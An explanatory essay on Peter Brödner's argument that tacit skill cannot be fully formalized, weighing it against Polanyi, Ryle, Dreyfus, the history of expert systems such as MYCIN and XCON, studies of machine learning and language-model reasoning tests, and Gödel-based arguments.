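# Peter Brödner on tacit knowledge and the limits of formalizing expertise

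## Who is Peter Brödner, and what is tacit knowledge?

Peter Brödner, born in 1942, is a German engineer and an honorary professor at the University of Siegen who writes about computers and work. His central claim is that people can do things before they can describe them, and that their descriptions never capture everything they can do. Programmers build software from descriptions, so on his account no program can contain all of a skilled person's competence.

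Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge from experience without being able to state it fully. Brödner also calls it "implicit knowledge" or simply *Können*, the German word for skill. Explicit knowledge is what people have put into concepts and statements, so they can write it down and pass it on. In explication, people reflect on a practice and turn part of it into explicit statements. In appropriation, they work a statement or a tool into their own practice until they can use it with skill. Brödner (2026) adds in *Computertechnik* that developers can formalize only explicit knowledge. To do so, they reduce a description of work to fixed symbols and rules that a machine can execute.

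Most of these ideas are older than Brödner's work, and he credits them to Michael Polanyi, Gilbert Ryle and Hubert Dreyfus. He adds experience from a career spent on factory technology.

### From machine tools to the theory of skill

Brödner studied mechanical engineering in Karlsruhe and Berlin. In 1968 he became an assistant at the institute for production automation of the Technical University of Berlin, where he took his doctorate in 1974. According to the University of Siegen's page *Prof. Dr. Peter Brödner (pens.)*, he then managed industrial development projects from 1976 to 1989, for the "Humanization of Working Life" programme and for the production-engineering programme at the Karlsruhe Research Centre. The projects dealt with the programming of machine tools, flexible manufacturing systems, production planning and what he calls "anthropocentric" production, meaning systems designed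 around the abilities of the people who run them. He encountered expert systems through this work, as part of the 1980s drive for computer-integrated manufacturing.

One of the projects, WOP (*Werkstattorientierte Programmierverfahren*, or shop-floor programming methods), which Brödner supervised in the second half of the 1980s, shows how the question of skill came up in practice. A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal according to a program. Either a specialist in a planning office or the machinist, who stands at the machine and knows how the material behaves, can write that program. WOP developed controls that suited the machinist. In *Laudatio für Peter Brödner*, the speech for the award of Brödner's honorary professorship, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2014) credits the project with influencing machine-tool controls for years. Such speeches are meant to praise, but Hirsch-Kreinsen had by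 then written a comparative study of how this technology developed in Germany and the United States.

The same speech describes *Fabrik 2000* (1985) as Brödner's most influential book. In it he argued that factories could choose between a "technocentric" path, which tries to replace skilled work, and an "anthropocentric" one, which relies on it. From 1989 to 2005 he was research director for production systems at the Institute for Work and Technology in Gelsenkirchen, where he studied computer-supported work and organizational change. He began teaching at Siegen in 2004 and retired a year later, but kept publishing. Hirsch-Kreinsen counted 274 publications by October 2014, when Brödner received the honorary professorship.

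In *From Taylorism to competence-based production* (2007), Brödner looked back on four decades and described a radical change in manufacturing "from objectifying to subjectifying work". The change started from the model of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, which separated planning from doing and divided labour into highly mechanized steps. Firms that completed the change had production that depended on the competence of the people involved.

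Six texts carry the argument about tacit knowledge:

- *Der überlistete Odysseus* ("Odysseus Outwitted", 1997) is his most theoretical book. Its thesis, in Hirsch-Kreinsen's summary, is that people have used their skill and cunning to build systems that now hold them captive.
- "The Misery of Digital Organisations and the Semiotic Nature of IT" (2009), in the journal *AI & Society*, treats computers as machines that operate on signs and asks what organizations must do to get any use out of them.
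- "'Super-intelligent' Machine" (2017), in the same journal, compares three waves of enthusiasm for the automatic factory, which came about thirty years apart.
- "Coping with Descartes' Error in Information Systems" (2018), also in *AI & Society*, sets out at length how tacit and explicit knowledge depend on each other.
- Brödner's *»Künstliche Intelligenz«: Dichtung und Wahrheit* (2023), "'Artificial Intelligence': Fiction and Truth", collects ten essays, among them the papers of 2017 and 2018, and opens with a new one on how language models compute.
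- "Computertechnik – falsche Versprechen und enttäuschte Erwartungen" (2026), a chapter in a volume on failing digitalization at work, asks why computer projects in organizations go wrong so often.

### Polanyi: knowing more than we can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already given the standard example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he points out that he can say he knows how to ride a bicycle, but this does not mean he can tell how he keeps his balance.

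Polanyi explained how cyclists keep their balance in *Personal Knowledge*. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed a quarter of the curvature is enough. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off.

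Polanyi explained the gap by distinguishing two ways of being aware of things. A cyclist attends to the road, and is aware of the tilt of the body and the pull of the handlebars only as things to rely on while doing so. Polanyi argues that people can say what they are attending to, but are uncertain or quite ignorant about the things they merely rely on. If they turn their full attention to one of those things, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge that people rely on without focusing on it, unlike a trade secret or a procedure that nobody has written down.

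Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge always covered more than physical skills. Rammert (2000), in *Nicht-explizites Wissen in Soziologie und Sozionik*, traces it to Polanyi's disagreement with Soviet Marxism's faith in science and with Western scientists who believed that strictly explicit procedures could justify their results. Polanyi gave face recognition as an example from perception. People take in a face as a whole, which is more than the sum of its separate features. He also described how an observer comes to understand another person's skilled movements by feeling a way into them from outside until they make sense as one person's action, rather than by registering them one at a time.

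According to Rammert, Polanyi concluded from all this that any attempt to formalize all knowledge and leave out the tacit part is self-defeating. The bicycle example does not support so strong a conclusion. It shows that riders cannot state what they do, and that stating it would not make anyone a rider. But someone else did work out the rule from outside, and the example does not rule out a machine that uses it.

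Drawing on Polanyi, Brödner writes in the 2018 paper that experts know more than they can tell, and that explicit knowledge is therefore always partial. His version of tacit knowledge covers more than skills like a cyclist's balance. It also includes judgment in complex situations, coping with uncertainty and the ability to work with others, and it grows when people make theories and tools their own. A single explanation may not cover all of these, since a planner who cannot justify a hunch about a delivery date may be in a different position from a cyclist who cannot explain balance.

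### Ryle: knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued against the belief that a person acting intelligently always consults a rule or plan first and then carries it out.

Ryle's main objection is a regress. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misjudge whether it fits the case. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end, and nobody would ever act. So people must sometimes be able to act intelligently without theorizing first.

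Chess illustrates the distinction. A boy who can recite the rules but keeps making illegal moves does not know how to play. Another boy who picked up the game by watching and always makes legal moves does know how, even if he has never heard a rule stated.

Brödner adopts Ryle's vocabulary and cites him for the principle that a successful practice comes before its own theory. He builds his account on this principle, treating experience as primary and conceptual knowledge as something that comes afterwards, when people reflect on what they already do. He also treats Ryle's "knowing how" and Polanyi's tacit knowledge as the same thing, which seems hasty. Ryle argued that being able to describe a skill is not what makes someone good at it. He did not argue that skill is beyond words, and good chess players can often say a great deal about their play. Ryle can therefore support the claim that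 skill comes first, but the further claim that only part of a skill can ever be stated has to rest on Polanyi or on some other argument.

### Dreyfus: skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, used similar ideas to criticize artificial intelligence. His *What Computers Can't Do* first appeared in 1972, and Brödner cites the 1979 edition. Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described everyday action as a direct bodily engagement with things. Someone walking through a crowded room normally responds to the gaps and obstacles without forming an inner picture of the room and computing a path. Dreyfus called this skilled coping and denied that it consists of following rules.

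In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, describe five stages of becoming an expert, with learning to drive as one of their running examples. The novice follows rules that need no feel for the situation, such as changing gear at a fixed speed. The advanced beginner has seen enough cases to use cues that are hard to define, like the sound of the engine. The competent driver faces too many cues to handle, so he picks a goal and uses it to decide what matters. The proficient driver senses straight away that the car is entering a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do. The expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

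Rules matter most to beginners. This contradicts the view that experts have learned more rules than everyone else and apply them faster.

The brothers based the stages mainly on descriptions of how pilots, chess players, drivers and language learners acquire their skills. They also ran a small experiment in which the international master Julio Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers read out at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own. The result comes from a single player, but it suggests that strong play does not need much conscious calculation. It cannot rule out that players unconsciously follow rules, as many cognitive scientists would say they do.

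Brödner's 2018 paper starts from a later book, *Retrieving Realism* (2015), which Dreyfus wrote with the philosopher Charles Taylor. Brödner takes from it the priority of the living body and the idea that a skilled person grasps a situation as a whole before dividing it into parts. He only partly accepts the opposition between coping and conceptual thought. He thinks the two complement each other, since people can act without reflection but can also stop and reflect when something surprises them or a routine fails. The paper's title refers to Descartes's "error" of treating conceptual knowledge as people's only access to the world. Brödner thinks Descartes was right to doubt how certain such knowledge is.

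### Expert systems and neural networks

Dreyfus first wrote against symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules that people have written. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies if-then rules, usually obtained from human specialists, to cases in a narrow field. For example, a rule for a machine shop might be that if the steel is hardened, the cutting speed must be reduced. Connectionist AI uses artificial neural networks, which developers build from connected layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, or parameters, adds them up and passes the sums through a fixed function. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the error on a large set of examples. The language model GPT, as Brödner described it in 2023, had 175 billion parameters, and nobody wrote any of them down as a rule. He calls these networks "adaptive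 systems" because he denies that adjusting parameters is learning. The difference between the two kinds of AI matters a good deal for his argument, because Polanyi's limit applies directly to an expert system, which needs a specialist who can say what he or she knows, whereas a neural network needs only records of what people have said or done.

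## Why can expertise not be fully written down, and is that why expert systems failed?

In "Coping with Descartes' Error in Information Systems" (2018), Brödner starts from the way people acquire skill and ends with what a program can contain. The argument has five steps:

1. People acquire skill by acting in the world, with their bodies and alongside other people. They are mostly unconscious of it, and it is normally enough to get by.
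2. Now and then a routine fails or something surprises them. Things they took for granted become conspicuous, and they stop to reflect.
3. In reflecting, they form concepts and make statements about what they had been doing. They can write these statements down, collect them and pass them on.
4. The statements cover only part of the practice, because experts know more than they can tell and because a concept leaves out whatever it does not name.
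5. The statements change nothing in practice until someone appropriates them. That takes skill, and it also adds to the skill with which people meet the next surprise.

Any gap in the statements becomes a gap in a program built from them. Brödner draws the process as two loops. In the inner loop, people maintain or gradually change their routines by carrying them out. The outer loop runs through explication and appropriation, both of which he regards as creative work that takes tacit skill.

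An invented example shows the whole cycle. A machinist is milling a thin-walled steel housing and hears the cut start to whine. She eases the feed without thinking, as she has done hundreds of times. This time the whine continues. She stops the machine, looks at the ripples on the steel and suspects that the wall is vibrating in time with the cutter. If so, a different spindle speed should help, and when she tries one, it does. She writes on the setup sheet: "Walls under 3 mm: reduce spindle speed by 15 per cent."

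The note is useful, but it leaves out the sound. She was not thinking about clamps, so it also leaves out that a clamp close to the wall would have made the change unnecessary. An apprentice who follows the note will at first slow down for every thin wall, including the well-supported ones. After a few weeks the apprentice can hear the whine too, and knows when to ignore the note. If a programmer turns the note into a rule in the planning software, the software will slow down for every thin wall until somebody changes the rule.

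### Where new explanations come from

The machinist's guess about the vibrating wall is what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, forming a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. In the pattern Brödner quotes from Peirce, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis H were true, C would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect that H is true. The machinist then uses deduction to work out what else should happen if H holds (here, that a different speed will stop the whine), and induction to interpret the test.

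Brödner's main example is Thales of Miletus, who is said to have measured the height of a pyramid without climbing it. Thales knew from experience that at any moment the shadows of upright objects are proportional to their heights. He set up a stick of length S and measured its shadow, s, and the pyramid's shadow, p. Since P/p = S/s, the pyramid's height is P = S × p/s. If a two-metre stick casts a three-metre shadow and the pyramid's shadow, measured from the point directly below its tip, is 210 metres long, the pyramid is 140 metres high.

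The hard part for Thales was seeing that a stick and a pyramid are alike in the one respect that matters, since anyone could do the calculation once he had the proportion. Brödner admits that Peirce's pattern does not help with seeing that likeness. He writes that the pattern would allow all sorts of wild hypotheses and does not explain where the hypothesis H comes from. He concludes that people find good hypotheses through a tacit skill in seeing likenesses, which they exercise without following explicit rules.

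Thales is a slightly odd example, since nothing surprising had happened to him. A bigger problem is that the lack of a known rule for finding hypotheses does not prove that there cannot be one. As early as the 1960s, the Stanford program DENDRAL used rules to propose molecular structures that would explain a chemist's measurements. Its designers had decided beforehand what counted as a molecular structure, so DENDRAL does not refute Brödner's narrower claim that computers cannot form a hypothesis that goes beyond an existing symbol system. But he supports that claim with cases of human discovery, which are not evidence about computers.

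### Hard to state, impossible to state, or useless without skill?

The five steps mix three claims that need different support: expertise is hard to state, nobody can ever state it completely, and even a well-stated rule takes skill to apply.

If expertise were only hard to put into words, people could eventually write most of it down. Someone did work out how cyclists keep their balance, and a good interviewer with enough time might be able to explain a machinist's skill.

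Brödner gives two reasons for claiming that statements are always incomplete. The first is Polanyi's observation about experts, which generalizes from cases. The second is the logical point that concepts cover only what they stand for and exclude everything else. This second point applies to every description. An engineer's drawing of a bridge leaves out nearly everything about the steel, yet people build sound bridges from drawings. Incompleteness therefore makes a program fail only if the missing part affects the task, and finding that out requires looking at particular tasks.

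The claim that rules take skill to apply rests on Ryle's regress of rules for applying rules, which would arise even if somebody had written down every rule of a trade. But Ryle's argument is about people, and the regress does not arise inside a computer, which does not look up a rule before following one. As Brödner himself stresses, its circuits just carry out the instruction. The argument applies more strongly to the person using the program, who has to decide whether a noise counts as "chatter", or a patient as "seriously ill", before typing it in.

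The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked the regress itself in *Knowing How* (2001). As they reconstruct it, Ryle needs two premises. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. The second is that whenever they use knowledge that something is the case, they first contemplate the proposition. The first premise is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to. The regress then continues only if contemplating a proposition is also an intentional action, and usually it is not, since someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door can turn it without deliberately thinking about that fact.

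Stanley and Williamson conclude that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. They must also know this under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly as someone who can act on it rather than someone who can only point to another cyclist doing it. Critics have replied that this condition reintroduces skill under another name.

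If Stanley and Williamson are right, Brödner is wrong to treat knowing how and knowing that as fundamentally different types of knowledge. That would not weaken his conclusion about software much, because a programmer needs the rider's knowledge in words, and Stanley and Williamson's theory does not require the rider to be able to put the known fact into words.

### Can people convert tacit knowledge?

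Brödner also cites the Japanese management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka, who argued that new knowledge comes from the interplay between tacit and explicit knowledge. Nonaka was much more hopeful than Polanyi and held that companies can convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. His best-known example is a bread-making machine that the Japanese firm Matsushita developed in the 1980s. The machine did not knead properly, so a software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, and the engineers added ribs inside the machine to imitate the movement.

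Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, calls Nonaka's account an "egregious misrepresentation" of Polanyi. For Polanyi, all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". A formula or a map means nothing without a person who can judge what it applies to, so wholly explicit knowledge would be a contradiction. Nonaka and his co-author Hirotaka Takeuchi described explicit knowledge as "words or numbers that anyone can understand". Ray objects that nobody could learn such a perfect language, or say anything new in it, without risking being misunderstood. In a 2009 paper with Georg von Krogh, Nonaka replied to his critics that tacit and explicit knowledge lie on a continuum and that conversion is movement along it.

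On the texts, Ray seems to be right about Polanyi. Brödner's position is between Polanyi's and Nonaka's. He accepts Nonaka's idea that people can transform skill into explicit knowledge, but "only partially", and he agrees with Polanyi that explicit knowledge does nothing until someone has the skill to use it. He could drop the talk of transformation and lose very little. The machinist used her skill to write the note on the setup sheet, but none of that skill turned into the note, and she still has all of it. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Harry Collins (2007) reached a similar view of Nonaka's case in *The Bread-Making Machine*. The machine imitates some of the baker's movements, and the people around it make up for the rest of what he knew.

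### Did expert systems fail at this limit?

Brödner thinks the history of expert systems supports his view. He recalls that "Experts leave, while expert systems remain" was a common slogan in manufacturing in the 1980s. He says the enthusiasm collapsed when people realized that competence rests on bodily skill that they can only partly make explicit. He points to the trouble developers had getting knowledge from specialists. He gives no figures for how many systems failed or why, and the two most famous ones do not fit his explanation very well.

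MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used roughly 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-positive, round and growing in chains, there was suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it was a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from possible conclusions to the facts that would support them, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing.

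Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, five from specialists on the Stanford faculty, and three from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight outside experts then judged the prescriptions without knowing that some came from a program. They found MYCIN's acceptable in 65 per cent of their judgments (52 of 80), and those of the five faculty specialists in 42.5 to 62.5 per cent (50 of 80 for the best). MYCIN had clearly reached the specialists' level on these cases, though a difference of two judgments does not show that it was better.

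The test started from written case summaries, so a person had already examined the patients and decided what to record. Tacit skill may therefore still matter in medicine, but it does not explain why hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. The program ran on a research computer with no link to patient records, a consultation could take half an hour of typing, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a wrong recommendation.

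The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) did use its expert system, XCON, every day. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began developing it in 1978 under the name R1. Customers ordered a DEC computer as a list of parts, and XCON checked that the list was complete, added missing components and worked out where everything would go. In a trial in late 1979, six experts checked its results for 50 orders and traced the errors to 12 faulty pieces of knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, XCON got all the orders right. Ten years later, Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of DEC estimated that XCON and its sister systems brought the company more than $40 million a year.

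XCON's main problem was maintenance. It grew from fewer than 800 rules in 1980 to 6,200 in 1987, and Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that about half the rules changed every year. DEC kept bringing out new products, so even a rule that a specialist had stated well could go out of date. Brödner could fairly reply that XCON's task was easy for an expert system because DEC's engineers had designed the parts and written down how they fitted together. XCON would still be a large exception to his account.

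### What the developers said

*Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis* (Frederichs and Rader, 1993) is a useful German source on ordinary commercial projects. Frederichs and Rader, of the Karlsruhe Research Centre, held interviews of about two hours with 16 developers at 12 sites in 1989 and 1990: nine software and consulting firms, one industrial company and two university groups. They did not inspect the systems, and they warn that people building a market tend to be optimistic about it. Most of the firms had done only one to four such projects.

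Frederichs and Rader asked developers whether there were areas of knowledge they could not get at. They had tacit knowledge in mind, but several developers did not understand the question. Others said they had never met the problem, because they took on only what their methods could handle. One said, "You should never reach the limits of modelling in the first place." Of the ten who gave a clear answer about how accessible the experts' knowledge had been, only three leaned towards "harder than expected".

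This seems to count against Brödner's view, but other answers are closer to it. Every developer denied that the finished system solved problems the way the expert did. Their models were meant to give equivalent results, sometimes by a simpler method, and one developer thought five parameters would be enough where the expert used twenty. Most thought it necessary to restrict the field, and four said they had agreed this with the customer at the start, taking into account which knowledge was accessible. One reported that some customers had expected to preserve all of an expert's knowledge, and that those projects ended early.

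Developers at two firms also described "brittleness", an abrupt drop in a system's reliability near the boundary of its field. One developer blamed this on the experts' own limited knowledge of that area. Another traced doubtful results to knowledge that the developers had missed or had not recognized as important. A third said that unforeseen situations would always arise, because interviews never capture a situation completely. Two said their systems agreed with the experts about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, though one of the developers thought that only a single-digit percentage of results was wrong.

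Frederichs and Rader also cite an interim report from the University of Dortmund, where researchers had followed 14 expert systems in industry and counted eight as failures, including all five that diagnosed technical faults. One of the Karlsruhe interviewees had described fault diagnosis as a mature application, which suggests that developers were too optimistic.

### Upkeep, cost, liability and fit

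The interviews also contain plenty of more ordinary reasons for failure. Customers usually wanted to maintain the systems themselves, but developers feared how they might change the rules. "New instances, yes, but not new rules!" said one. Eight developers found the work more laborious than introducing conventional software. When projects missed their goals, developers blamed customers who no longer wanted to put in the effort, users who did not accept the system, and overly ambitious goals. One large company reportedly gave up on a diagnostic system because the product it was meant for would not be on the market long enough to justify the work.

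Expert systems also had trouble fitting into the rest of the organization. Early ones often needed special computers that did not work with the customer's existing ones, and customers' data-processing departments tended to resist the projects. In one case a staff council vetoed a finished system because it would have merged two departments. Liability seems to have affected how systems were designed more than whether they failed. Developers mostly dealt with it by calling their programs support for experts and leaving the decision and the responsibility to the user.

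The best evidence on abandoned systems supports the same conclusion. In *Early Expert Systems* (1995), T. Grandon Gill followed up nearly a hundred commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s. By 1992 only about a third were still thriving. Most of the others went out of use because users did not accept them, developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. These systems had not fallen short technically or economically.

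So Brödner's explanation at best partly explains why companies dropped the systems they had built. It better explains why other systems were never built. If developers avoided tasks where they expected to hit the limits of formalization, those limits would have caused few of their failures but left few tasks that they thought suitable. That may be a large part of why the market stayed so small.

Some of the ordinary reasons are also hard to separate from his. A company has to keep updating its rules partly because its products change, and partly because each new case can reveal something the expert never mentioned. Narrowing the field could also make a system unnecessary. Frederichs and Rader mention an expert system in the car industry that was confined to a small and stable field, and its users stopped needing it because they soon learned what it would recommend.

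## Does the argument hold against systems that learn from examples?

Even if no expert can state the rules of a skill, a machine might learn it from examples of what experts do. An inspector who cannot explain how she spots a bad weld can sort ten thousand photographs of welds into good and bad, and an engineer can train a neural network on the sorted photographs.

The American economist David Autor discussed this possibility in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). "Polanyi's paradox" is his name for the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform easily but cannot describe. He saw two ways around it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that few unexpected situations arise, or they can use machine learning, which infers a rule from examples. Nobody has a definition that fits all chairs and nothing else, but engineers can train a program on thousands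 of labelled pictures of chairs. Autor was unsure how much machine learning could achieve. He noted that some researchers expected such programs to be right on average but to miss the most important exceptions.

Brödner describes connectionist AI as an attempt to get around the limits that he thinks defeated expert systems, so he needs reasons beyond Polanyi's to think it will fail. His main reasons are that developers skip the analysis of the work, that the results are only probable and hard to check, that the practices behind the data keep changing, and that signals inside a computer carry no meaning.

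### Fitting a function to examples

Brödner says that connectionist AI uses a "simple trick" to avoid analysing and formalizing a practice. Developers choose the structure of a network largely by trial and error, and leave the rest to training.

Brödner shows how this works with a small language model that predicts a word from a single neighbouring word. Every word has one list of numbers for when it is the given word and another for when it is a candidate. To score candidate j, the model multiplies the given word's list by the candidate's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It then turns the scores u into probabilities:

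p(j) = exp(u_j) / [exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_V)], where V is the number of words in the vocabulary.

Suppose the given word is "drill" and the only candidates are "bit", "press" and "cloud", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the next word in the training text is "press", its probability is too low. The training program changes the numbers slightly so that "press" scores higher after "drill" and the other two score lower, then moves on to the next pair of words. GPT models are far more complicated and take many earlier words into account, but their training also reduces prediction errors step by step, without anyone having to explain what a drill is.

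Brödner regards this as a defect, but it is also why Polanyi's limit does not apply directly. He himself cites a theorem by Kurt Hornik (1991), implying that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Training may not find them, and the data may not be good enough. Still, it gives no reason to think a skill is out of reach just because nobody can state it.

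Experts don't have to describe what they know to a system that learns from examples, but the data still has to reflect that knowledge. For example, engineers could put a microphone on a milling machine, record which cuts left ripples in the steel, and train a network to recognize the whine a machinist hears from her cutter, without asking her to describe it. But if nobody recorded where the clamps were, the network could not learn that a clamp close to the wall prevents the problem. Brödner has a good practical point here, since an engineer who had analysed the work might have thought to record the clamp positions.

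Brödner thinks adaptive systems can make sense for well-defined tasks under stable conditions, where occasional errors are tolerable and developers apply the systems as carefully as they would a statistical regression. His examples are classifying images in quality control, classifying speech sounds and translating simple everyday texts. He concedes more here than he seems to think, because inspectors and translators rely on judgments that they can only partly explain. He therefore already accepts that a system can reproduce some of the results of tacit skill.

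### Uncertain results and changing practices

Brödner objects that a fitted function gives only approximate or probable results unless a real causal relationship underlies the data. Users cannot see how a result came about, so they cannot tell whether to act on it. He also points out that developers often know little about the origin or quality of their data.

But human experts are uncertain too. In the MYCIN test, outside specialists rejected many of the Stanford faculty's own prescriptions. We should judge a system by how often it is wrong compared with the people who would otherwise do the job, and by whether anyone will notice its mistakes. If a camera system rejects a good casting, a worker can take another look. Brödner's objection is much stronger when someone asks a language model about an unfamiliar illness, because they may have no way to check the answer.

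Brödner's argument about change starts from the habits that social practices follow, which he considers essential for connectionist AI to work. But habits drift, so data about how people behaved last year can mislead about next year. The system can also change the practice it models. For example, a bank that uses a network to decide who gets a loan never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

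This is a real problem, but not only for neural networks. DEC had to keep rewriting XCON's rules, and experts also have to relearn their jobs. Developers can retrain a network without interviewing anyone, provided that people keep producing new examples. Brödner cites work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showing that language models trained repeatedly on generated text, rather than new human text, lose the rarer expressions and eventually degenerate. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this by keeping the original human text and adding generated text to it.

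### Passing on the best workers' practice

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied how tacit skill can spread in a workplace. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company that introduced an assistant based on a GPT model. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers, and agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The developers had trained it on past conversations, using data on how each had turned out and which agents were the top performers.

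The company introduced the tool in stages, so Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. With the tool, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30 per cent for the least skilled and least experienced. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

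Two further findings suggest that the tool passed on the best agents' practice. After it arrived, the weaker agents wrote more like the stronger ones. And during outages, when the suggestions stopped, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they had apparently learned from it.

This is fairly strong evidence that software can pass on a skill without anyone first making it explicit, since nobody had to ask the top agents for their rules. But the evidence comes from one company, which did not assign the tool at random, and text chat suits the method unusually well because the written record contains nearly everything the agents did. Brödner could also point out that the agents still had to judge each suggestion and adapt it to the customer. That is appropriation in his sense, and he has no objection to software that supports it.

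### The Alice test

Brödner says that language models fail at simple logic because they do not understand the text they process, and that such flaws cannot be fixed even in principle. His evidence is a test that Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) describe in their paper *Alice in Wonderland*. They told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

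Most models did very badly, and the better ones were erratic. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Yet models correctly answered a control question with the same answer, which asked for the total number of girls in the family. They could evidently do the arithmetic and keep track of who was female, but could not reliably combine the two when they had to answer from the brother's point of view. They often gave confident explanations for their wrong answers.

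Brödner understates how well the best models did when he says that all the models mostly failed, except ChatGPT 4 in a few cases. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, give average scores of 59 per cent for GPT-4o, 51 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 48 per cent for GPT-4. When the better models answered correctly, their reasoning was usually correct too, although small changes in the numbers could disrupt it. Nezhurina and colleagues did not conclude that the models could not reason at all.

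Newer models do better, especially "reasoning models", which are trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Nezhurina and colleagues tried them on three related puzzles about friends, cousins and colleagues. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 per cent, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20 per cent. o1-preview was almost always right on the cousins puzzle, but its score on the colleagues puzzle ranged from under 60 to over 80 per cent when only one number changed. Most other reasoning models were still very uneven. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports a similar result for smaller reasoning models trained on the written reasoning of larger ones.

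High scores on the original puzzle are hard to interpret because it has been public since May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved it almost every time but did badly on a close variant about Alice and her brother Bob. The newest commercial model in these tests, o3-mini, dates from January 2025, so the results cannot show how the models of late 2026 would do. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on different puzzles and found that they responded to how a problem looked rather than to what it required. Those models ran without extended reasoning, the feature that seems to have helped most on the Alice puzzles.

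Brödner was right that the models of 2024 were unreliable in ways their fluent answers hid. But a change in training reduced these failures more than it should have if they followed from how all language models work.

### Gödel's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Brödner also makes a more ambitious argument, based on the incompleteness theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, in which fixed rules determine what counts as a proof. It applies to any formal system that is consistent (never proves a contradiction), can express basic arithmetic, and has proofs a computer could check.

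Gödel gave every formula a number. In Brödner's version, the sign x has the digit 8 and the equals sign has the digit 5, so the formula x = x becomes 858. Proofs get numbers too, so statements about what the system can prove become statements about numbers, which the system can express. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also confirm that this proof exists, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since G amounts to the claim that it has no such proof, G is true.

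Brödner concludes that mathematicians can reach insights beyond the formal systems they build, by reflecting on those systems from outside and using what Peirce called abduction. He calls this creative act a mark of natural intelligence. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had already used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines.

The usual reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Gödel showed that G is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove this conditional statement too. To know that G is true, a person must also know that the system is consistent, and people have no general way of seeing that. In an example from Brödner's own essay, Bertrand Russell's paradox threw mathematics into crisis at the beginning of the twentieth century by showing that the accepted way of forming sets led to contradictions. Mathematicians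 had trusted an inconsistent system without noticing. The theorem therefore does not show that people escape the limit, because if human mathematical reasoning follows some very complicated algorithm, it may have a Gödel sentence of its own that people cannot recognize as true.

Brödner's remaining point is about creativity. Inventing the numbering of formulas was creative, but Gödel's theorem does not establish who or what can invent such things. Brödner writes that computers only carry out what people have already thought. This is a claim about what computers can produce, and later developments have tested it.

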